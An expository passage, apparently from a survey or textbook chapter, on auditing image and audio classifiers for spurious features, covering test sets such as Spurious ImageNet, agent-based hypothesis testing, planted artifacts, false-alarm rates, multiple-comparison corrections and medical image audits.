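After their audit flagged neurons for palm trees, Indian people and carts, Dreyer and colleagues tested whether these concepts could make ResNet50v2 predict "ox" without an ox. They generated pictures of the concepts with Stable Diffusion, recorded the model's "ox" scores, and calculated the AUROC for separating these scores from those of real ox pictures. A high AUROC is desirable because it means that real ox pictures nearly always score higher.

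The AUROC was above 0.98 for each concept alone and 0.91 for pictures that combined all three by showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees. The network ranked "ox" among its top five classes for more than half of the combined pictures.

This effect is weaker than an auditor might expect from the flags. A real ox outscored a picture of palm trees in more than 98% of pairs, and outscored even the combination in 91%, so a relevant neuron for palm trees doesn't mean that the network generally mistakes palm trees for oxen. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, their averages would be at least 2.9 standard deviations apart for a single concept and 1.9 for the combination. A class can also be in the network's top five without being its answer.

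The flags and the test measure different things, because the flags are based on relevance in pictures that contain an ox. A palm tree may contribute noticeably to the score in such a picture but be far from enough to produce a high score without the ox.

However, the test doesn't rule out that the network uses the concept, because it doesn't compare the pictures with similar ones that lack it. Suppose a street scores 2 for "ox", the same street with palm trees scores 6, and a real ox scores 14. The palm trees triple the score, yet the AUROC could still be close to 1. The top-five result is better evidence of an effect, since a randomly chosen class would be in the top five of 1,000 only 0.5% of the time. Even so, a rural scene with a cart should favour farm animals over, say, kitchen appliances.

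VGG-16 reacted much less than ResNet50v2 to the combination with palm trees. This agrees with the audit, which found relevant neurons for palm trees only in ResNet50v2. When savanna replaced the palm trees, the AUROC fell below 0.9 for both networks. Both had seemed to rely on carts and savanna in the audit, so the flags helped predict which combinations would lower performance.

The image generator can also introduce errors. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, 2026) reports that such generators learn correlations and often fail when a prompt contradicts them. A generator that has mostly seen carts with animals might add an ox unprompted, and the model's ox score would then rise because the image really contains an ox. Auditors should therefore check the images before interpreting the scores.

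### *Spurious Features Everywhere*

Real photographs don't contain the generator's mistakes. In 2022, Neuhaus and colleagues used them to test spurious features on a large scale. They called a feature *harmful* if it could make a classifier predict the class even when the object was absent from the image.

To find candidates, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations in the last layer before the output, and $w_k$ the weights that connect them to class $k$. The researchers multiplied the two neuron by neuron to get a list $\psi_k(x)$, whose entries add up to the class score apart from a constant. They then calculated the principal components $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of these lists over the training pictures of the class. With $\bar\psi_k$ for the average list, component $l$ contributes

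$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\ v_l\big\rangle$$

to the class score. Suppose a layer has two neurons, a picture differs from the average by (2, 1), and the components are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The first contributes 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 and the second 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. Together they contribute 3, exactly the amount by which the picture's score exceeds the average.

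The researchers examined a ResNet50, which has 2,048 components per class. To narrow these down, they first took the 128 with the largest variance. For each of these, a program started from a plain grey picture and changed its pixels, within a limit, to increase $\alpha_l$. The researchers then kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. This favours features that are sufficient by themselves for the network to predict the class. The method also requires an adversarially robust network, one trained to resist small deliberate changes to pixels, because with an ordinary network the pictures would be meaningless noise.

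For each component, a researcher then looked at the generated picture, the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps for all six pictures. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mostly showed something other than the object, the training pictures consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps highlighted it. A second person rejected 15 of the 337 marked components, leaving the 322 features mentioned earlier.

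#### Photographs of the feature alone

For 100 of these features, the researchers searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for pictures with a high $\alpha_l$. They selected 75 per feature and published them as a test set called Spurious ImageNet. Two people had to agree that each picture showed the feature but not the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to still predict the object's class.

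A classifier's score on this set is an AUROC, averaged over the 100 classes. It measures how well the predicted probability of a class separates real examples of it from pictures that show only the feature. The last column gives the score after the researchers switched off the spurious components:

| Network | Training data | Score | Components switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 | 0.763 |
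| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet with 21,000 classes, then 1,000 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet with 21,000 classes, then 1,000 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-L, from CLIP | LAION-2B | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Training on more classes seems to reduce the problem but does not remove it. Some spurious features, such as bird feeders and flags, are classes of their own in the larger version of ImageNet, which may explain the improvement.

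The score of 0.630 can't be compared with the 0.98 for palm trees, because Spurious ImageNet contains only pictures that some classifiers, including the robust ResNet50, had already misclassified. The set shows that many real photographs of feeders make classifiers predict "hummingbird", but not that a typical feeder does. Models that weren't used to select the pictures have an advantage, which may explain some of the difference between the first row and the others.

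The objection that a classifier may have no correct class to choose does not apply to some of the photographs. Classifiers labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. A jet of water can also lead them to label a fountain as a "fireboat", although "fountain" is a class too.

To switch off the components, the researchers subtracted their positive contributions from the class score:

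$$f_k^{\text{new}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\,\in\,\text{spurious}} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\ 0\}$$

For the robust ResNet50, this lowered ordinary accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the new errors came from classes like "puck", where cropping often removes the object and the classifier had relied on the surroundings to get the right answer. The improvement to 0.763 confirms that these components contributed to the mistakes. But 0.763 is still far from 1, so other components must also respond to the features or to things that appear with them.

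### Tests on newer models

Those classifiers date from 2022 or earlier. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) compares Spurious ImageNet with generated pictures on similar networks (three versions of ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16). The generated pictures were more likely than those in Spurious ImageNet to fool the networks in every class tested except "flagpole". More recent work has focused on models that answer questions about pictures.

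*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe et al., 2025) tested five such models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.2-11B, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2-VL-7B and, in a later revision, Qwen-3.5-9B. One of its datasets used the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, though not its photographs. For each object, GPT-4 suggested things that often appear with it, and an object detector ranked real photographs by how clearly they showed each suggested item. The researchers then asked the model whether it could see the object in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. They did this for photographs with and without the object, which gives four groups.

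Comparing the four groups separates two kinds of harm, missed objects when a cue is absent and false reports when it is present. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported nonexistent hydrants seven times as often in street scenes as in other scenes. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the most influential cue lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 67.6% on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The presence of such cues increased its false reports 26-fold.

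A disadvantage of real photographs is that the groups may differ in ways other than the cue. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden. The program also keeps the cue with the largest gap for each object, and the largest of many gaps will usually be above zero by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that chance doesn't explain them.

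*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) studied cases where a model reports an object that isn't in the image. For 380 kinds of object, including the 100 from Spurious ImageNet, it generated pictures that made a model answer "yes" when asked if it could see the object, although an object detector found none. It then searched a web-scale collection for similar real photographs and kept those with the same effect. For PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, it found more than 19,000 clusters containing 950,000 photographs in total. These photographs also caused false reports in seven other models, including Qwen2-VL-72B.

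In one cluster, PaliGemma mistook ordinary beads for a leopard. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the link may be "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern. An auditor would be unlikely to list beads as a spurious concept. As with Spurious ImageNet, the program looks for failures, so we can't tell from the number of photographs how often the models fail in ordinary use. All the models in these two studies are small or have newer successors, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

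### Planting an artifact

The tests so far check individual flags. To evaluate a whole auditing method, researchers can plant an artifact, such as a watermark, in most training pictures of one class. They train one model on the altered pictures and another on the originals. The audit should flag the watermark in the model trained on the altered pictures. If it also flags the watermark in the other model, that second flag is probably a false alarm.

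Before running the audit, researchers must check that the altered model learned the correlation. Suppose it labels 1% of pictures of other objects as "carton", and 60% after the researchers add the watermark to them. For the clean model, the figures are 1% and 2%. The watermark's effect is 59 percentage points in the altered model and 1 point in the clean one, so training on the artifact accounts for 58 points. If the difference were close to zero, the altered model would not use the watermark, and an audit that reported no problem would be correct.

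Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, ran into this problem with Waterbirds. They wanted to measure how well sparse autoencoder features isolate the background, by removing the features that carry the correlation and calculating

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy after removal} - \text{original accuracy}}{\text{accuracy of a probe trained without the correlation} - \text{original accuracy}}$$

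The score's denominator is the accuracy lost because of the correlation. If accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, a random error of half a percentage point in the numerator changes the score by 0.02. If accuracy falls only from 95% to 94%, the same error changes the score by 0.5. The researchers dropped the score because it was noisy and uninformative for their models (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP), which didn't seem to have picked up the correlation.

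Vitry and colleagues' classifiers, by contrast, were right only 45.9% of the time on the worst-affected group in Waterbirds. So the dataset's usefulness as a test depends on the model and how it was trained. Hosseini and colleagues left out Waterbirds and CelebA because they consider these datasets too easy for models that answer questions about pictures without further training.

Even when a model has learned an artifact well, the artifact may be easier to find than a natural cue. A watermark with a fixed shape and position is a simple target, whereas a kitchen consists of many things that vary from picture to picture. Researchers can make the test harder by varying the artifact's appearance and how often it appears with the class.

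### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that automates both the guessing and the testing. SAIA uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write and run experiments on a vision model. It can look up the real pictures that score highest for a class, generate or edit pictures, and record how the scores change. It doesn't need access to the vision model's neurons.

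Once SAIA has a conclusion, such as "the model prefers teddy bears in educational settings", a separate language model writes ten descriptions of pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. All 20 include a teddy bear, but only the first ten place it in an educational setting. An image generator draws them, and the program compares the two groups' average scores. If the gap is too small, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts another round. In this example, it found that pictures tended to score high when a child was playing with the bear, whatever the setting. SAIA can run up to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four.

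#### Models with known reliance

To evaluate the agent, the researchers built 130 models covering 18 kinds of reliance. They didn't train these models on a correlation. Each one combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. If the attribute is missing, the program lowers the detector's score. The reliance is therefore certain, and its strength $\alpha$ is adjustable. (The paper calls $\alpha$ the factor that multiplies the score, but also treats 0.9 as stronger reliance than 0.5, so the actual factor is presumably $1-\alpha$.)

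The main measure is the share of 20 newly generated pictures for which SAIA's description correctly predicts a high or low score. This share rose over the rounds and was higher than for three alternatives: a description based only on the highest-scoring pictures, an agent that doesn't check its conclusion, and the best of ten such agents. SAIA's advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. When the model's reliance was strong, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, with 50% meaning no difference. This comparison doesn't measure how often the preferred description was right.

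The researchers also built ten models that rely on two attributes:

| The model needs | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both attributes | Without self-checking | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Either attribute | Without self-checking | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

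The second half of the table matters for audits because it covers models that respond to either of two attributes, as a carton classifier would if it accepted either a watermark or a web address. One of the models preferred benches that were wooden or on a beach. SAIA described this as a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings, probably because such benches are often wooden. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent tends to stop after finding one attribute.

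SAIA's expectations also affect its results, and its descriptions were less accurate for models with unusual biases, such as an apron detector that favours men. The image generator can be biased too. It almost always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. When the researchers varied the proportion of men and women in the generated pictures, SAIA still found that a tie detector relied on men. It needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men, because it had fewer pictures of women for comparison. In another test, the researchers made half of the generated pictures not match the prompt, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these cases.

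#### Findings in real models

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector trained for autonomous driving. They repeated the comparison with real photographs to make sure SAIA's findings didn't depend on generated pictures. The table gives average scores with and without the attribute. CLIP's scores measure similarity to a phrase and YOLOv8's measure detection, so only the gaps within a row are meaningful.

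| Model and object | Attribute | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen at an angle or from behind | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The gaps are always in the same direction, but their sizes differ greatly. In a fifth finding, about wine glasses in CLIP, the gap shrank from 0.06 to 0.01. For pedestrians, it doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. If crosswalks alone explain the pedestrian gap, that would be alarming in a car, since people also cross elsewhere. But real photographs with a crosswalk may also show pedestrians larger or less hidden. Adding a crosswalk to the photographs that lack one, without changing the pedestrians, would help separate these explanations.

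## False alarms and missed cases

Testing a flag by editing or generating pictures takes time, so an auditor needs to know how many flags are likely to be right. If spurious components are rare, most flags can be wrong even when the detector is good.

Suppose a layer has 2,000 components, 20 of them spurious. A detector catches 80% of the spurious components and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

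| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 115 | 1,885 | 2,000 |

Only 16 of the 115 flags, about 14%, are correct. Harmless components outnumber spurious ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.8% of the harmless components.

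The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it compares one spurious component with one harmless component at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. If the suspicion scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC would be the same if 1,000 of the 2,000 components were spurious, but 94% of the flags would then be right.

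AUROC also reveals little about the top of the ranking, where an auditor starts. Suppose detector A ranks 79 harmless components first and all 20 spurious ones next. Detector B ranks 19 spurious components first but puts the last one below 1,580 harmless ones. Both detectors misorder 1,580 of the 39,600 pairs of spurious and harmless components, so both have an AUROC of 0.96. An auditor with time for 19 checks would find 19 spurious components with detector B and none with detector A.

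Precision among the top flags, meaning the share of the first 10 or 50 that are correct, captures this difference. It is also easier to measure, because the auditor only has to check those flags, whereas computing an AUROC requires the correct label for every component.

### Quotas and thresholds

An audit that flags a fixed share of components will flag some even in a flawless network. DORA usually flags 1%, which is about five neurons in a layer of 512. If the network is flawless, all five are false alarms, and if the layer contains 50 watermark detectors, the audit misses at least 45 of them. A quota is a sensible way to decide what to inspect first, but the number of flags doesn't measure how flawed the network is.

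With a fixed threshold, the number of flags can vary. An auditor can choose the threshold by running the audit on models known to be clean. If the threshold is the highest outlier score from 20 clean networks, another clean network trained in the same way has a one in 21 chance of exceeding it.

Raising Vitry and colleagues' threshold from 0.55 to 0.7 would have removed every flag on their clean digit classifiers, but it would also have missed any real shortcut that scored between those values.

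### Testing many components at once

Another way to set a threshold is to calculate a *p-value* for each component, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Flagging every p-value below 0.05 would produce about 100 false alarms among 2,000 components with no connection to watermarks. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

In a well-known 2009 demonstration, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. Some directions in its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p-values below 0.05.

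According to *Go Figure* (2025), people often cite the salmon study as evidence that brain scans are unreliable, but its message was that researchers should correct for the number of tests. Even after a correction, noise can occasionally produce a false positive.

A *permutation test* is one way to get a p-value. Suppose a neuron is more active on each of four watermarked pictures than on any of four clean ones. If the watermark made no difference, all 70 ways of labelling four of the pictures "watermarked" and four "clean" would be equally likely. Only one of them puts the four highest activations in the watermarked group, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

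Now suppose an auditor tests ten concepts and sorts the p-values. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure compares the $i$-th smallest of $m$ p-values with a limit that rises with $i$:

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

Here $q$ is the share of false alarms the auditor will tolerate among the flags, on average. With $q$ at 5%, the five smallest p-values might look like this:

| Rank | P-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
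|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 | no |

The other five p-values are all above 0.1. Without a correction, the auditor would flag five concepts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the last rank whose p-value is within its limit and flags every concept up to that rank, which gives three. The stricter *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and flags only the concept with a p-value below 0.005. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flags. In the example of 2,000 components, 86% of the flags were false alarms.

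A Bonferroni correction for 2,000 components lowers the p-value threshold to 0.000025. Four pictures of each kind can never produce a p-value that small, however clear the difference. The auditor would need at least nine of each.

A small p-value from shuffling the labels is evidence that a component responds to watermarks, but not that the model learned to use them. Alain and Bengio's probes, for instance, classified digits from an untrained network far better than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. A result should count only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network.

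Audits of vision models use these safeguards unevenly. TCAV includes a significance test, and *SPELUNKA* resamples its collection but doesn't correct for testing many items. Bykov and colleagues use a Mantel test, a kind of permutation test, to check that DORA's distances agree with human ideas of similarity, but they don't give p-values for the neurons it flags. SpRAy, PCX and SemanticLens don't give an error rate for their flags.

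### Rare but valid, common but spurious

A better threshold can't help if the audit scores a valid feature as more suspicious than a spurious one. Suppose 3% of the pictures in a carton class show flattened boxes, which the model correctly recognises by their fold lines, and 70% have a watermark. The formula for squared distance from the class average gives the fold lines a score of about 32 in a flattened box and the watermark a score of about 0.4 in a watermarked picture. Any threshold low enough to flag the watermark would also flag the fold lines.

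Outlier detection can flag valid reasoning because it is rare. Pahde and colleagues warn that a medical model may behave unusually because it is using a real clinical sign that it rarely uses, and most of the outliers DORA found in CLIP also seemed to be rare but natural concepts. Outlier detection can also miss a spurious concept that is so common that it becomes part of the model's normal behaviour, as the watermark did in PCX's prototype for cartons.

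The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that automatic methods replace an expert's judgement with assumptions about what shortcuts look like. One common assumption is that a few pictures lack the spurious feature. If every training picture has it, a method based on that assumption cannot detect the shortcut.

A second method can help, depending on how the auditor combines the two. Suppose both have the error rates from the first example and make their mistakes independently:

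| Flag a component if | Spurious components caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags it | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| Both detectors flag it | 13 | 5 | 72% |
| Either detector flags it | 19 | 193 | 9% |

Requiring agreement removes most of the false alarms but misses more spurious components. Accepting either flag does the reverse.

Real detectors seldom make independent mistakes. Two outlier searches will both tend to flag rare concepts and miss common ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the table indicates. An outlier search and a comparison with expected concepts probably share fewer mistakes. A different version of the same method can also catch what the first one missed. Pahde and colleagues applied SpRAy to a skin-cancer model and found that pictures with rulers were scattered among the rest when it used pixel heatmaps, but formed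 a group when it used relevances from a hidden layer.

A clean reference model, like those researchers train when they plant an artifact, helps identify false alarms. If the audit flags snow in both the suspect model and the clean one, the artifact can't be the reason for the flag. Auditors have to compare concepts rather than individual neurons, because neuron 154 in one network has no particular connection to neuron 154 in another.

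An auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is can't remove it from the training data to train a clean reference model, and another publicly available model may have the same flaw. For example, sensitivity to Chinese watermarks is common among ImageNet networks, so it would seem normal if an auditor compared one of these networks with another.

### Flaws in the outlier detectors

An outlier detector can also classify an image correctly for the wrong reason. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) tested three kinds of detector on altered handwritten digits and on photographs of industrial products with defects, where the abnormal pixels in each picture were known.

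The first detector used kernel density estimation, which scores a picture by its distance from normal examples. An autoencoder compressed and reconstructed each picture, then measured how much the reconstruction differed from the original. A deep one-class model measured how far a picture's neural network features were from those of normal pictures.

The researchers then made heatmaps of the pixels responsible for each score and measured how well these matched the actual defects. Their "Clever Hans score" is the detector's AUROC minus this match, both in percent. These are the products with the highest score for each detector:

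| Detector | Product | AUROC | Match with the defect | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

All three methods detected these defects very well but relied largely on other parts of the image. On wood, for example, kernel density estimation responded more to the grain than to the holes. The table shows the worst cases, and inaccurate heatmaps could explain some of the mismatch.

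Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the errors more to the structure of the detectors than to the data. When a picture has many pixels, its distances to all the normal examples are similar, so kernel density estimation in effect measures its distance from the average picture. Wood grain varies from board to board and adds to that distance across the whole picture, while a hole affects only a few pixels.

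The same arithmetic could affect an audit that looks for outliers among activations or relevances. Suppose 512 concepts vary independently, and the detector adds up each concept's squared distance from its mean, measured in standard deviations. For ordinary predictions, the sum averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A watermark concept five standard deviations above its mean adds about 24 to the expected sum, which is less than one standard deviation. With only three concepts, the same watermark would stand out clearly. The detector can therefore flag a prediction for many small differences that don't matter and miss one that has a single large difference.

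Averaging the three detectors' standardised scores gave a detector that relied less on the wrong pixels than the deep one-class model but had a lower AUROC. This trade-off may be worthwhile, because a detector that uses the wrong features can fail when conditions change. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that a simple distance-based detector relied partly on fine background detail. When they resized the photographs with a better method, which smooths away some of that detail, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

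### Looking for an unknown flaw

Adebayo and colleagues measured both false alarms and missed cases in their 2022 study of planted artifacts. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some models, they gave the training pictures of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

To check whether a model had learned an artifact, the researchers added the artifact to pictures the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the artifact's class, and normal if, for every artifact and class, fewer than 10% switched.

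They then compared heatmaps for tagged pictures with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The similarity measure is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A good heatmap method should score high for models that use the tag and low for models that ignore it.

| Heatmap method | Bone age, uses the tag | Bone age, ignores it | Dogs, uses the tag | Dogs, ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
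| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the heatmaps hardly differed between normal and spurious models, so someone looking at them could easily and wrongly conclude that a normal model used the tag. For the blurred background, the heatmaps of spurious models barely resembled the ideal one, even though the researchers knew what to look for. For bone age, the scores were between 0.13 and 0.21.

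TCAV was less prone to false alarms, since it did not indicate that normal models relied on the artifacts. When the researchers tested for the artifacts, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they looked only at legitimate concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models.

Choosing concepts automatically with ACE did not solve the problem. ACE cuts pictures into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts for TCAV, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

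#### Two hundred human judges

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. These are the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
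|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, explanations made people more cautious about the spurious model, lowering its rating from 4 to 3. But participants who saw influential training images were just as cautious about the normal model.

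Experienced auditors might do better than these participants, of whom only 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Medians on a five-point scale are also a coarse measure. Among people who saw only predictions, those who received a warning rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

#### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than Adebayo and colleagues' measures suggest. They said the similarity scores were hard to interpret. In one of their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.

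They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each of three artifacts, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, using pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart by their explanations, using 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each. When the explanations were heatmaps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98.7% on the other. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with pictures that had no artifact and came from unaffected classes, where people could see nothing suspicious.

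This shows that reliance on an artifact can leave traces in heatmaps that look normal. But the classifier was trained on 70 models with exactly the same artifact, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have such examples. When a flaw is rare, most of the flagged models can also be false alarms. If one model in 20 has the flaw and the classifier is right 80% of the time for models with and without it, only 17% of the models it flags have the flaw.

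*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge. It describes sparse autoencoders, a newer tool, as promising for simple spurious features but says they often fail on data unlike their training data.

### The cost of human review

Reviewing flags on everyday pictures can be quick. At the speed of Neuhaus and colleagues' reviewer, the 115 flags from the first example would take less than nine minutes. A specialist who needs two minutes per flag would take almost four hours to review them, and they cover only a single layer of one model.

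Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the flagged components that are spurious and 10% of those that are harmless. That leaves about 14 correct flags and 10 incorrect ones, so roughly four in ten confirmed flags are still wrong. If a second reviewer with the same error rates checks independently and both must agree, about 13 correct flags and one incorrect flag remain. But both reviewers may make the same mistake if the concept examples are misleading.

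In Neuhaus and colleagues' study, the second reviewer rejected only about 4% of the first reviewer's choices, but this disagreement rate doesn't include spurious components that the first reviewer overlooked.

Missed cases are even harder to estimate, because reviewers normally see only what the audit flagged. In the first example, four spurious components remain among 1,885 unflagged ones. An auditor who inspected 100 of these at random would have only about a one in five chance of finding any of the four.

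### An audit that counted its errors

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (September 2026) shows how reporting could improve. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes paired each of five target sounds with another sound that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one model on recordings in which the two occurred together and another on recordings without the accompanying sound.

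Before judging the audit, the researchers checked which models had learned the shortcut by comparing their recall, averaged over the target and all other sounds, with and without the accompanying sound. The drop in recall was statistically significant for four of the five pairs. The model for dogs and clocks had not learned the shortcut, so it served as an additional control.

To audit a model, a program found the parts of each recording that most affected the prediction. Six audio-language models described these parts, and a language model looked for recurring concepts. The program kept only concepts that appeared in the results of at least three of the six audio-language models.

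| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the accompanying sound | Recall without it | Concept that revealed the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None (shortcut not learned) |

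The audit clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. In the fourth case, birds, someone would have to listen to the recordings to learn that the continuous sound was wind. None of the six models without a learned shortcut produced a concept for the accompanying sound, so Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms.

That count covers only the shortcuts the researchers had planned. The clean applause model also produced "Explosion", "Beep" and "Crowd Noise". The researchers attribute "Explosion" to audio-language models misidentifying applause. But the model may really have used crowd sounds, since 21 of the 30 applause recordings had labels for them. An auditor who didn't know which shortcuts were planned would have had to investigate all three. Six clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. An audit that raised false alarms on 39% of clean models would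 still have a 5% chance of raising none on six.

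## Audits of medical image models

In ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, every labelled band-aid is in a picture of an ordinary mole. A classifier trained on these images may learn that a band-aid means a harmless mole, and could then dismiss a melanoma that has a band-aid beside it. Pahde and colleagues looked for shortcuts like this in three collections of medical images, using several audit methods on each, and in heart-signal recordings (ECGs).

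| Collection | Task | Real artifacts | Planted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (skin) | Tell eight types of lesion apart | Band-aids, rulers, skin markings, reflections | Black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir (endoscopy) | Disease or no disease | Insertion tubes, mainly without disease | Timestamp in 10% of pictures with disease |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Enlarged heart or not | Pacemakers, mainly with enlarged hearts | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |

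Some of the real artifacts carry medical information. A dermatologist usually marks the skin for a reason, and a pacemaker is a sign of heart trouble. But a classifier that relies on them may do worse on patients whom no doctor has examined or treated yet.

All the networks learned the planted artifacts. When the researchers added the artifact to every test image, a ResNet50's accuracy fell from 87% to 28% on skin lesions, from 97% to 60% on endoscopy and from 81% to 42% on X-rays. Each artifact therefore caused a serious flaw that an audit should detect.

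### Which method found what

The table shows the results of three methods, which the researchers applied to one class at a time. They used SpRAy to group predictions by their hidden-layer relevances, a second method to compare neurons by relevance, and PCX to look for typical ways of predicting the class.

| Artifact | Network | SpRAy, hidden layer | Neurons compared by relevance | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
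| Black circle (planted) | ResNet50 | Outlier group | Outliers | Own prototype |
| Timestamp (planted) | ResNet50 | Outlier group | Group, but not outliers | Own prototype |
| Brightness (planted) | VGG16 | Outlier group | Not found | Own prototype |
| Ruler | ResNet50 | Outlier group | Outliers | Not reported |
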